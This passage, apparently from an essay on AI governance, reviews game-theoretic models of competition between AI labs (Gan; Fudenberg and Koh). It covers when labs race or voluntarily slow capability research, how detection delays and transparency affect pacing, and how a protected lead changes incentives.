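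This complicates the case for limiting chips, because a limit would delay AGI but might not make it safer. It also gives some support to mergers between labs, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list among the policies that can sometimes help. However, a merger would leave fewer people in charge of a very powerful technology, and Gan's model does not include any harm from that.

In the 2016 race model, adding teams could sometimes lower the risk by making it more likely that the winner would be very capable and therefore careful. The labs in Gan's model are identical, so adding more of them can't lower the risk in this way.

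### When firms might slow down without a law

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it, so no lab can respond to a rival who cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change the speed of their capability research at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed, which is a fraction *g* of the maximum speed of capability research. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research.

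A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does. What the firms do depends on the danger of racing, *λ*:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and they can't keep up a joint slowdown.
- If *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, and racing in every situation no longer makes sense for both.

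The lower limit is the extra profit growth the firms would get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper limit is what a leading firm gives up by slowing down when its rival races regardless. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the firms hold back.

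Voluntary pacing therefore has a better chance in this model than in Gan's. In the middle range, each firm can promise to go slowly as long as the other does, and the threat of a renewed race makes the promise believable. Katzke and Futerman described the same trust dilemma for governments. Real labs can change speed when a rival does, which is closer to this model than to Gan's, but there are more than two of them.

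The firms also have to know how dangerous racing is. If they underestimate the danger, they will race in cases where the model predicts they would slow down. A safeguard that makes it less dangerous for capability to get ahead of safety may lower *λ* enough to restart the race. Research that helps safety keep up with capability doesn't have this drawback.

### Hidden capabilities

Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival finds out. A firm that breaks a joint slowdown can race undetected during that delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half the top speed, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

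Pacing fails below the lower limit, however short the delay is, and can survive any delay above the upper limit. Between the limits, it survives only if the delay is short enough. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the values used above, with a discount rate of 3 and a danger that stays constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| Danger (*λ*) | Longest delay at which pacing can last, in the model's units of time |
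| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

These illustrative values don't describe real companies, but they show how much the tolerable delay can vary. When the danger rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the slowdown can continue despite a delay about seven times as long.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside a lab. This supports the first of Amodei's three steps only if the evaluators can tell rivals what they see. If a rival trusts METR, it can learn something useful even from a heavily redacted report like the one on Anthropic. Otherwise, it still has to wait for the next release.

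*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives a reason for caution about partial transparency. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and each firm worries that its rival may be the type that never stops. Firms with little trust in each other race until disaster strikes, while firms with moderate trust may either stop at once or never stop. When trust is moderate, learning about a rival somewhat faster can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is much faster.

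In the 2016 model, by contrast, bitter rivals can be safer if they don't know each other's capabilities. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. In the 2026 models, a firm that can see its rival can also respond to it. The newer assumption seems more realistic, since AI labs release models every few months and can change course in between.

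The threat of a response works if rivals know how capable a lab's internal models are, even if they don't know how the lab built them. A lab could therefore report its progress promptly and still keep its methods secret. That would lose the benefit Gan finds in full openness, but it wouldn't give every rival the means to catch up.

### What a protected lead is worth

Gan doesn't discuss theft, but it should affect *κ*, which measures how much a head start is worth. A head start is worth less if a rival can steal the finished model within weeks, so better security should raise *κ*, at least where the likely thief competes for the same customers. When Gan doubles *κ*, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the risk rises from 75% to 81%. When Gan halves *κ*, they put in 8% and the risk falls to 49%.

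This quantifies the earlier objection that good security makes winning more valuable. The numbers don't account for the main counterargument, that a stolen model would also put a less careful developer at the front of the race.

The 2016 model assumed that a team could use a lead only to be more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead also brings in profits, so the leader has to decide whether to give some of them up for safety. If safety research is not far behind, the leader may pause and let its rival catch up. If it is far behind, waiting would take too long, so the leader keeps racing to preserve its advantage. In this model, protecting a lab's lead is therefore less likely to make it cautious the further behind safety research is.
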